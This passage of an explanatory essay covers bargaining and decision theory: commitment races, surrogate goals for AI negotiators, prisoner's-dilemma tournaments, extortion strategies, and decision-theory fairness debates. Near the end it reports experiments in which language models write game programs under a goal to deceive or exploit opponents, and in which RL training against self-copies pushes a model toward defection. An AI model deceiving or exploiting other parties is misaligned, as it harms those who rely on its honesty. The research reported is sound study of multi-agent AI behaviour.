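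The problem remains even when agents have good intentions. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose they are dividing ten hectares of land and the second system can't use more than five. The Nash solution gives each of them five, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 6.67 to the first and 3.33 to the second. If each insists on the rule that favours it, their demands total 11.67 hectares and they go to war, each believing the other is the bully.

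Economic models give similar results. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), players can pay to commit to a demand, and incompatible commitments destroy whatever they are dividing. If they play once, anyone who commits demands the whole amount. If they play repeatedly and each agreement becomes the default for the next round, patient players can avoid almost all waste, provided commitment costs little.

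#### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If somebody demanded 6 of 10 units and he thought 5 was fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side would then average slightly less than 5, so it would gain nothing by demanding more, however early it committed. He would still average about 3.3, whereas always refusing would leave him with nothing.

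Against a 9-bot, the same rule means agreeing slightly less than five ninths of the time. The 9-bot then averages just under 5, and the agent using the rule averages about 0.56. In a population of only these two types, the 9-bots earn less at every mix. But the rule can fail if some agents always give in, as CDT agents do. With a share c of CDT agents, a rare 9-bot averages about 9c + 5(1 − c) = 5 + 4c, which is more than 5 even if c is tiny. The refusal rate needed to keep 9-bots out therefore depends on how many agents always give in. If 20% of the population are CDT agents, the others have to agree less than four ninths of the time.

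Critics of Yudkowsky's answer point out that the other side may have committed before it knew your policy. Someone who expects 70% of opponents to give in can expect 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 from a 9-bot, more than the 5 they would get from a fair demand. So writing the 9-bot is a reasonable bet, even though both sides do badly when it meets you. Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build will be like that. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky accepted that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either.

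A more optimistic post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), argued that an agent could escape the race by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from causing a disaster.

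### Making collisions less costly

Another approach doesn't settle who gives way, but tries to reduce the damage when nobody does. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed "safe" Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave nobody worse off however the players would have played it. The players don't have to agree on what is fair, or even on what would have happened without the change.

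Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this could work in chicken. They give the second driver a third option, conceding, which always gives that driver 0 and the first driver 8. The second driver would never choose it, since swerving is always better. But both drivers can use it if they make binding promises beforehand. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they then carry out the plan they agreed on for that combination.

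| | Second writes "dare" | Second writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| First writes "dare" | −2 each | 5 for the first, 3 for the second |
| First writes "swerve" | 3 for the first, 5 for the second | 4 each |

If at least one of the drivers writes "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first hands over some of the 8 units: 3 if only the second wrote "swerve", 5 if only the first did, and 4 if both did. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Each payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Neither ends up worse off, whatever they would have done in the original game.

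*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes that programs that read each other's code could do something similar by renegotiating. Each program works out its usual move. If the two moves would lead to a wasteful conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome better for both. In the division game, two programs that each demand 6 could settle for 4 each instead of getting nothing.

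Renegotiation could encourage programs to demand more by making clashes less harmful to them. Suppose that after a clash, each program gets whatever the other's demand leaves over. A program that demands 9 from one that demands 5 would then get 5 instead of nothing, so it would no longer have any reason to demand less. Its opponent would get only 1, and an opponent that expects this may refuse to renegotiate at all. Renegotiation also can't help a CDT agent that meets a 9-bot, because the 9-bot has no code for renegotiating and the CDT agent gives in anyway.

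A "surrogate goal" is a version of the idea that only one side has to adopt. Oesterheld came up with it in 2016 at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob instructs his AI negotiator to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the negotiator refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

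In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Training the model further on suitable examples worked much better than just explaining the goal in the prompt. So did splitting the task into three separate prompts, in which the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation. The last prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't use the knowledge that the threat is harmless as a reason to give in less often. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

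## Tournaments and training runs that have been carried out

People have run contests between programs like these since 1979, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated game, the same two players play many rounds, and each can respond to what the other did earlier. Axelrod's programs couldn't read each other's code, so they could respond only to each other's earlier moves.

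### Tit for Tat

*The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes Axelrod's first tournament. Axelrod received 14 programs and added one that chose its moves at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

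The shortest program, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's last move. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted it.

Tit for Tat can't outscore its partner in a match. Each time it defects, it is copying an earlier defection, so its partner has always defected either equally often or once more. That one extra defection is worth 5 points, which means that Tit for Tat finishes either level or 5 points behind. Suppose that two Tit for Tats and a DefectBot hold a small tournament of their own:

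| Match over 200 rounds | Result |
|---|---|
| Tit for Tat against Tit for Tat | 600 each |
| Tit for Tat against DefectBot | 199 for Tit for Tat, 204 for DefectBot |

The DefectBot wins both its matches but comes last, with 408 points to 799 for each Tit for Tat. Axelrod ranked programs by their total points, so a program got no credit for finishing ahead of its partner in a match.

Some of the experts tried cleverer strategies. One program, JOSS, played like Tit for Tat but answered cooperation with defection 10% of the time. Tit for Tat would retaliate in the next round, just as JOSS went back to cooperating, and the two would then take turns defecting. This earned each of them an average of 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Eventually JOSS would make another unprovoked defection, and both programs would defect for the rest of the match, earning 1 point each per round. JOSS lost points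 this way with one partner after another.

Tit for Tat's success depended on who else entered. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone submitted it to his second tournament, which had more than 60 entries from people who had read his analysis of the first. It finished 24th, and Tit for Tat won again. In 2017, *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* described strategies that computers had trained against more than 170 opponents. They won standard tournaments against the whole collection.

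### Forcing an unequal split

Tit for Tat does well overall without ever beating a partner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies with roughly the opposite property. A player who uses one can make sure that it gains, say, three times as much as its partner over a long match, whatever the partner does. If X is the extortioner's average score per round and Y is the partner's, the strategy enforces

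X − 1 = 3(Y − 1).

The 1 on each side is the payoff for mutual defection, so the equation compares what the two players gain above that level. Other multiples are possible.

The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. To see how it works, start with a player who always repeats its own last move. Its chance of cooperating is 26/26 after it has cooperated and 0/26 after it has defected. Then adjust that chance after each kind of round:

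| Last round | Extortioner's gain | Partner's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × partner's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 26/26 − 4/26 = 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 26/26 − 13/26 = 13/26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | +7 | 0/26 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long match, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the upward and downward adjustments must cancel out. Each adjustment is proportional to the extortioner's gain minus three times its partner's gain. These differences must therefore average zero, so the extortioner's average gain is three times its partner's.

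A partner that always cooperates averages about 1.91 points against this strategy, and the extortioner averages 3.73. If the partner always defects, both average 1. The partner therefore does best by cooperating fully, even though the extortioner gains three points for each point the partner gains. Press and Dyson point out that an extortioner can leave its strategy running unattended if its partner only adapts to get a higher score. A partner that thinks the extortioner is paying attention may refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better deal, which makes the situation resemble the Ultimatum Game. An extortioner that really has left its strategy unattended is then in the position of a 9-bot.

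Tit for Tat belongs to the same family, with a multiple of 1, so in the long run it always scores the same as its partner.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which volunteers played against either extortionate or generous programs, with the score again being the player's own points. When the match was long and the volunteers knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate programs scored higher than the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* finds that when finishing ahead also earns a bonus, extortion persists even if partners try to punish it.

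### Extortioners among themselves

When two extortioners play each other and each is set to gain three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything, and both get 1 point per round. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) examined how this affects such strategies in an evolving population, where success now meant a growing share of the population.

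Among CooperateBots, the extortioner from the table spreads until it makes up four ninths of the population, by which time everyone's average score has fallen from 3 to about 2.5. CooperateBots get 3 points from each other and 1.91 from an extortioner, while extortioners get 3.73 from a CooperateBot but only 1 from each other. Extortioners don't spread among Tit for Tats. Tit for Tat forces equal scores and the extortioner forces a three-to-one split of the gains above 1, so both get 1 when they meet. Tit for Tats get 3 from each other, so they average more than extortioners at every mix of the two.

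Adami and Hintze's main example is a related strategy that holds its partner to an average of 2 points whatever the partner does. They set it against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

| | Against the controlling strategy | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| The controlling strategy gets | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov gets | 2 | 3 |

The controlling strategy beats Pavlov in every match, by 2.45 to 2. But the two strategies score the same against the controlling strategy, and Pavlov scores higher against Pavlov than the controlling strategy does, so Pavlov takes over the population from any starting share. Adami and Hintze confirmed this in simulations with 1,024 agents, including some in which the controlling strategy began with 60% of the population.

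They then let mutations change the agents' strategies. Starting from a population made up entirely of the controlling strategy, evolution led to a generous cooperator that returns to cooperating 42% of the time after both players defect. This happened even though the controlling strategy narrowly beats that cooperator in a population without mutation. Most mutants of the controlling strategy no longer control anything, and the strategy does poorly against them.

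Agents with the controlling strategy do better when they can recognise each other, as CliqueBots do. If they carry a label and cooperate with others that carry it, they can take over a population of DefectBots once they make up more than 20% of it. But if the defectors can also recognise and cooperate with each other, the labelled agents need to make up more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expected any such advantage to be brief, since others can copy the label or evolve one of their own.

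#### Recognising partners by how they play

Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015), in *The Art of War*, explain why a match between two players is a poor guide to a population. When only two players exist, your lead is simply the amount by which you outscore the other. In a large population where your type has a share f, its average lead is

f × (what you get from your own type − what the others get from your type) + (1 − f) × (what you get from the others − what they get from each other).

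A newcomer's success therefore depends almost entirely on the second term. The newcomer has to get more from the residents than they get from each other, whether or not it beats them. Once its type is common, the first term matters most, and the type has to do well against itself. Tit for Tat can't lose a match by more than 5 points, yet the best way to play against it changes with f. A newcomer should cooperate with Tit for Tats while its type is rare and defect against them once its type is the majority.

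Lee and colleagues built a player that makes this switch. It spends its first ten rounds with each partner testing how that partner plays. Others of its kind choose their test moves by the same rule, so it can recognise them without labels or reading their code. After those rounds, it cooperates with its own kind. It usually cooperates with other players too while it is rare, but defects against them once it is common, at which point it is in effect a CliqueBot.

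Each run started with one newcomer among 99 residents and continued until one type had died out. There were at least 10,000 runs for each pair of types. Five per cent of moves were random errors. A newcomer with no advantage would take over in 1% of runs.

| The 99 residents | How often the newcomer took over |
|---|---|
| CooperateBots | 58% |
| Extortioners | 51% |
| Tit for Tats | 44% |
| DefectBots | 5.5% |
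| Pavlovs | 2% |

None of these types ever took over a population of the new players.

In all of this work, many agents share a population but still play in pairs. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes that each player has very little control over the others when three or more people play the same game, so extortion should be harder there.

### The tournament with visible source code

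In 2013 a LessWrong user ran the kind of single-round contest that Howard had imagined 25 years earlier, with his payoffs. Each program got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. Programs had ten seconds to choose a move. A program that took longer or crashed was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if that program had defected. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports 21 entries.

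The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning entry, which defected 80% of the time, scored 39 points. Two programs that defected 50% of the time came next, with 38 and 36.

Scores in a single run depended a lot on luck. Three identical entries, all CooperateBots, scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader therefore ran the tournament another 100 times, and the ranking changed.

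| Entry | What it did | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated with CooperateBots, defected against everyone else | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | tried to find and copy other simulators, but always defected in the tournament | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | defected 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | tested how its opponent would behave | 34 | 34.4 |
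| THE BLACK KNIGHT | tossed a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | tossed a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| nshepperd | tried to apply a version of PrudentBot's rule, but often crashed | 25 | 26.6 |
| Three CooperateBots | cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 |

Some programs that examined their opponents beat the coin-tossers, but the two best performers were close to DefectBots, which a working PrudentBot could have handled easily. The programs that tried to cooperate selectively ran into several problems.

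Randomness made programs harder to inspect. The usual way to inspect an opponent was to run its code, but a random program may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Random play still does worse than always cooperating against an opponent that runs your program once and copies the result. If you cooperate with probability q, you average 1 + q points, so tossing a coin gets you 1.5 and always cooperating gets you 2. But some entrants used more elaborate tests, which a random program could pass by luck.

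Another problem was that programs could exploit the ten-second time limit. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so any opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1, while Quinn's program still got 1. Quinn explained that these opponents were going to defect anyway, so he "might as well lower their score". The wait didn't raise his own total, so it made sense only as a way to finish ahead.

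Some entrants also made mistakes. The PrudentBot variant crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other programs, as many of the serious entries did, and its author hadn't realised it would. People who put a lot of work into their entries also expected others to have done the same. BloodyShrimp's program, for example, cooperated with CooperateBots partly to get more sophisticated opponents to cooperate with it, but few of those had entered.

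The organiser ranked the programs by total points, as Axelrod had, but gave only one prize, half a bitcoin, to the winner. One reader objected that the single prize turned a game in which everyone can gain into a winner-take-all contest. If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40, more than the winner scored. The average was just over 29. The result isn't evidence against FairBot or PrudentBot, since no working version of either took part.

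Programs that simulated each other did better in a repeated version in 2014, which had 11 entries and matches of 100 rounds. Only the higher-scoring programs advanced from each stage. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs reached the final, cooperated throughout and tied. All three used simulations to work out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would.

In another 32 runs, a program called TatForTit won alone by defecting shortly before the end of a match. Against one of the usual finalists, TatForTit lost 2 points by doing this and its opponent lost 5. The opponent's author remarked that the move would be stupid for a player trying to maximize points, but worthwhile in an elimination contest. The 2014 tournament scored programs by points but selected them by rank, so it rewarded the same kind of spite that Schaffer found among firms.

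### Programs that language models write

Language models can now take the programmer's role. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could read strategic code by showing them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate with a CooperateBot for ten rounds in a row. The best of the 2025 models they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after they removed the comments and the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

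They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, a model could read the program its opponent had just used and rewrite its own. The researchers gave the models one of three goals: to maximise their payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped.

All three types generally scored best when their opponent had the cooperative goal. The other two types exploited the cooperative models only somewhat. The programs examined their opponents' code much more in the first match than in later ones. By then the models had seen how their opponents played and could adjust between matches instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler, as the models dropped their code-reading routines and settled on variants of Tit for Tat.

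The researchers used the average payoffs to calculate which goal would spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when its opponent takes one of that colour. The plain payoff maximisers took over this game from almost any starting mix. The cooperative type can therefore survive in one game and die out in another, even when the same model writes all the programs.

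This approach avoids some of the difficulties of 2013, because a model can predict what a program will do without running it or proving anything. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models this way, as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's code. But the predictions may be wrong, and a model that misjudges one program in eight can't offer FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that programs with random elements were the hardest to judge, as the entrants in 2013 had.

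Their experiments used two players at a time. They left larger groups for later work, and suggested studying whether two models would join forces against a third. So we can't tell from their results whether language models would write something like a CliqueBot for orthonormal's three-player game, or would tolerate a free rider as TDT agents do.

### Training a model against its own copies

In August 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a later version of the same model, on prisoner's dilemmas against itself. They told the model that the other player was another instance with the same weights, reading the same text. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

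Before training, the model's reasoning often led it to cooperate. In one example, it first gave the usual argument for defecting, then accepted the argument about exact copies and cooperated.

The researchers used reinforcement learning. For each of 32 prompts, they collected 16 responses at a time and scored each response by the average number of points its move would earn against the other 15. Training made responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

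If 12 of the 16 responses cooperate, a cooperating response meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, so its grade is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. A defecting response meets 12 cooperators and gets 24/15, or 1.6. The table gives the grades for other mixes.

| Responses that cooperate | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
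| 8 of 16 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 16 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 of 16 | – | 0 | 0 |

Defecting always earns about 1.13 more than cooperating, so each round of training makes defection more common, and the group's average falls from 1 towards 0. Training acts on the responses as natural selection acts on the agents in Dai's population.

Training also changed what the model said about decision theory in general. Across 1,000 samples, it became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On a set of 130 questions that distinguish CDT from EDT, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Asked whether it was irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the model said yes in 18 of 20 tries, up from none.

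The change was not very consistent. When the researchers asked instead whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, the model still answered no every time, and usually ended up arguing that cooperation was rational. The grading rewarded only the move, not the reasoning behind it. One reader who prefers FDT thought that FDT should probably recommend defecting in this training set-up too, and suggested that the model moved towards CDT because CDT offers the more straightforward argument for defecting.

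The experiment measured success relative to the rest of the group, so it can't show that CDT earns more. Two copies of a model that always defects get 0 points each when they play each other, while two copies of a model that always cooperates get 1 each. The same method would have trained the model to cooperate if the researchers had graded each response against an exact duplicate of itself. The experiment does show that a model can pick up a general sympathy for CDT from a reward with no mention of decision theory.

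The researchers chose a very simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe. They thought companies were very unlikely to train their models directly on twin prisoner's dilemmas. But companies may train models extensively in other multi-agent settings, where the researchers expected that a similar pressure towards CDT might exist, though perhaps a much weaker and noisier one.

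## Whether these contests are fair

When researchers trained Kimi K2.6 against its own copies, defecting earned better grades than cooperating in every mixed group. A supporter of LDT could accept this as a defeat or object that the contest was unfair. To assess the claim that rational agents win, we need a way to decide which response is right. The claim is false if every contest counts, because anyone can design a contest that rewards irrationality. But it becomes trivially true if we call a contest fair only when the right theory wins. A useful definition of fairness must therefore let us judge a contest before we know the result.

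### Why one-boxers are richer

Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly over Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers nearly always leave with far more money than two-boxers. Some philosophers count this difference as evidence against two-boxing, and Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend that argument in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012). They argue that everybody can see in advance that one-boxing has the better average return, so CDT recommends an option that its own followers expect to do worse.

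Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard reply in 1978. They wrote that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for being irrational, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Ian Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) explains the reply with a problem called Bluecomb. It has the same two boxes, but an observer puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Yet Blue gives up the $1,000 in the other box every month, and Green couldn't have done any better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor scans people's brains for a feature that one-boxers tend to have, then one-boxers are rich because they have the feature, and two-boxers never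 had the same opportunity.

If blue-eyed people started taking both boxes in Bluecomb, they would each be $1,000 richer. But if one-boxers started taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor would notice, and most of them would be $999,000 poorer.

Both sides can agree that a comparison is fair only if the agents' circumstances are the same, apart from their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. They disagree about what a choice makes a difference to. A CDT agent counts only the effects of its choice, so it treats the contents of the box as a circumstance and concludes that one-boxers had better luck. A TDT agent counts everything that depends on its decision procedure, so it treats the contents as part of the result. So you have to decide which theory is right before you can tell whether the one-boxers' wealth is evidence for TDT. David Lewis called the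 dispute a standoff in 1981.

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the two-boxers' excuse in another way. In a Frankfurt case, someone does something of their own accord, but a hidden device would have made them do it if they had been about to choose otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts the usual view that this person had no opportunity to do otherwise can't also say that two-boxers had no opportunity to get more.

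Wells looks for a problem in which nobody can blame their circumstances. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for nothing, which is worth $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for it, which loses $2,000 on average. Nobody would pay if that were all. But a predictor has also guessed whether you will pay, and has set a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects you to take it for nothing, the light is on.
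- If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects you to pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

With a perfect predictor, people who have seen the light average the following amounts.

| | Those who pay $3,000 | Those who take the box for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Paying is better news in both rows, so an EDT agent that sees the light will pay. It knows this beforehand and expects to lose $2,000 on average. It can pay a $2,000 fee to decide without seeing the light, in which case it will take the box without paying for it. It accepts and loses $1,000 on average, including the fee. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box without paying and gains $1,000 on average. A UDT agent does the same, because no rule for responding to the light changes what is in the box.

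Wells concludes that EDT agents do worse here despite having the same opportunities. Ahmed disagrees in *Equal opportunities in newcomb's problem and elsewhere*, arguing that Wells's example could describe any of four different problems and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each.

### Paying agents for what they do

Yudkowsky's definition of fairness limits what the organiser may base payoffs on. In an "action-determined" problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent has done. In a "decision-determined" problem, it can also depend on what the agent would do, but only in choices the agent actually faces at some point in the problem. The agent's name, genes and way of thinking can't matter in either. No agent can beat a CDT agent at action-determined problems, and none can beat Yudkowsky's ideal agent, Gloria, at decision-determined ones.

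The usual form of Newcomb's problem is decision-determined. Nozick's original version wasn't quite, because his predictor left box B empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin. Two people who both took only box B could therefore get different amounts, depending on how they had decided.

Yudkowsky argues that selfish people naturally reward someone for what that person would do, though this may seem arbitrary. In his version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver would have to spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue you, and wants $100 in return. The driver cares only about whether you will pay, not how you reason.

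Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in that problem. They accept that no theory does best everywhere, since a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to people who follow EDT. They claim only that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals in fair problems, provided that someone can make "fair" precise. They had not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

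Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that "depends only on how it behaves" means different things to supporters of different theories. CDT's supporters can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. EDT's supporters can count every correlation as dependence, and then EDT often does best. FDT does best only if "depends" is read in a way that favors FDT. In a later post, Schwarz imagines a dinner where supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different options.

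Schwarz also describes a problem he thinks FDT loses. You are deciding whether to have children, which would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advises against having children, you probably don't exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent with the same father stays childless and is happy. One defender of FDT replied that a fair version would give each agent a father who follows the agent's own theory. A CDT agent's father would then have stayed childless, and the agent wouldn't exist. In Schwarz's version, the CDT agent benefits from a decision it wouldn't have made itself, as a CDT agent does when it hides among TDT agents.

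#### What it means to get the most

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT gets the most utility, but they sometimes mean over an agent's whole life, sometimes on average if it faced the same problem repeatedly, and sometimes across situations the agent isn't in. MacAskill also thinks it begs the question to say that FDT does best in the classic problems, because each theory has its own way of calculating an option's value.

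In MacAskill's own example, you have to take one of two boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted you would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb there. FDT recommends taking Left, which MacAskill considers worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

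The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski replied that we should judge a rule by its expected payoff before the agent learns anything. Someone whose rule is to take Left saves $100 and almost never finds a bomb there. By that measure, the rule is worth having unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. This gives "gets the most utility" a precise meaning, whether or not taking Left is sensible. However, Demski was describing UDT, and said that the definition works for single-player problems but doesn't deal with games that have several players. We therefore can't use it to decide whether TDT agents should have won in a population.

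MacAskill suspects that FDT is about what sort of agent to be, while CDT and EDT are about which act is right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) says the debate is at an impasse and likewise suggests that the two sides are trying to do different things.

### Penalising a theory without naming it

In 2012, a LessWrong user found problems in which TDT agents do worse even though nobody checks which theory anyone follows. In one, Omega offers you the two boxes from Newcomb's problem. Before you arrived, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem, rather than predicting what you would do. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if it took both.

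A TDT visitor knows that its choice will match the simulated agent's, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. The simulated agent does the same, so box B is full for every visitor. A CDT visitor takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If box A held $999,999 instead, the TDT agent would still take only box B, and the CDT agent would get nearly twice as much.

Another of the problems has ten boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000. Omega simulates a TDT agent many times and puts the money in the box the agent is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. A TDT agent does best by picking each box with equal probability. The money then goes in box 1, and the agent averages $100,000. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and get $1,000,000.

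One reader suggested that a slightly different agent, TDT-prime, could take both boxes in the first problem and win, because Omega wouldn't recognise it as TDT. Another replied that Omega doesn't recognise anybody. If TDT-prime reasons the same way as the simulated agent, each takes both boxes, and TDT-prime gets only $1,000.

Omega doesn't examine the visitor in these problems, so the problems seem to meet Yudkowsky's definition. But his argument for Gloria also requires that every agent have the same list of decisions and payoffs. In the two-box problem, a TDT agent can get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both, while a CDT agent can get $1,000,000 by taking one or $1,001,000 by taking both. An organiser can therefore ignore who the agents are and still give them different lists.

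The orphanage case on Arbital has the same structure. Omega's decision to bomb the orphanage depended on what LDT recommends, regardless of who later found the $20 bill.

Omega could simulate an agent with a different theory instead.

| Omega simulates | TDT visitor gets | CDT visitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| a TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| a CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| an agent with the visitor's own theory | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

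When Omega simulates a CDT agent, the agent's choice leaves box B empty and everyone gets $1,000. That is the only reason nobody can do better than the CDT visitor.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a simpler game in a footnote. It punishes anyone who makes the same move as a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while Carl, a CDT agent, might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should instead compare Fiona's result with Carl's when he has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

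One could compare populations that each contain only one type of agent. TDT agents would then do much better than CDT agents in both Dai's game and orthonormal's, but this comparison only measures how well a group does when all its members follow the same theory. A person couldn't use it to decide whether to follow TDT when others don't. It also gives no reason to prefer TDT agents to CliqueBots, which do just as well among their own kind.

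### Earning less and giving money away

Every decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people for following that rival. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make this point in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, citing Skalse, and conclude that we can't expect a theory to earn the maximum in all circumstances. In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, a critic imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. The reply is that one can imagine a similar government for any theory.

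Oesterheld and Conitzer think it is much worse for an agent to lose money voluntarily, when it could have walked away. They describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. You may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box you buy contains the $3 only a quarter of the time, so you lose 25 cents on average.

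A CDT agent buys a box anyway. It reasons that the contents are already fixed and that at least one of the boxes holds $3. So at least one box has a 50% or better chance of holding the money and is worth $1.50 or more. Once the agent has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box it chose is probably empty.

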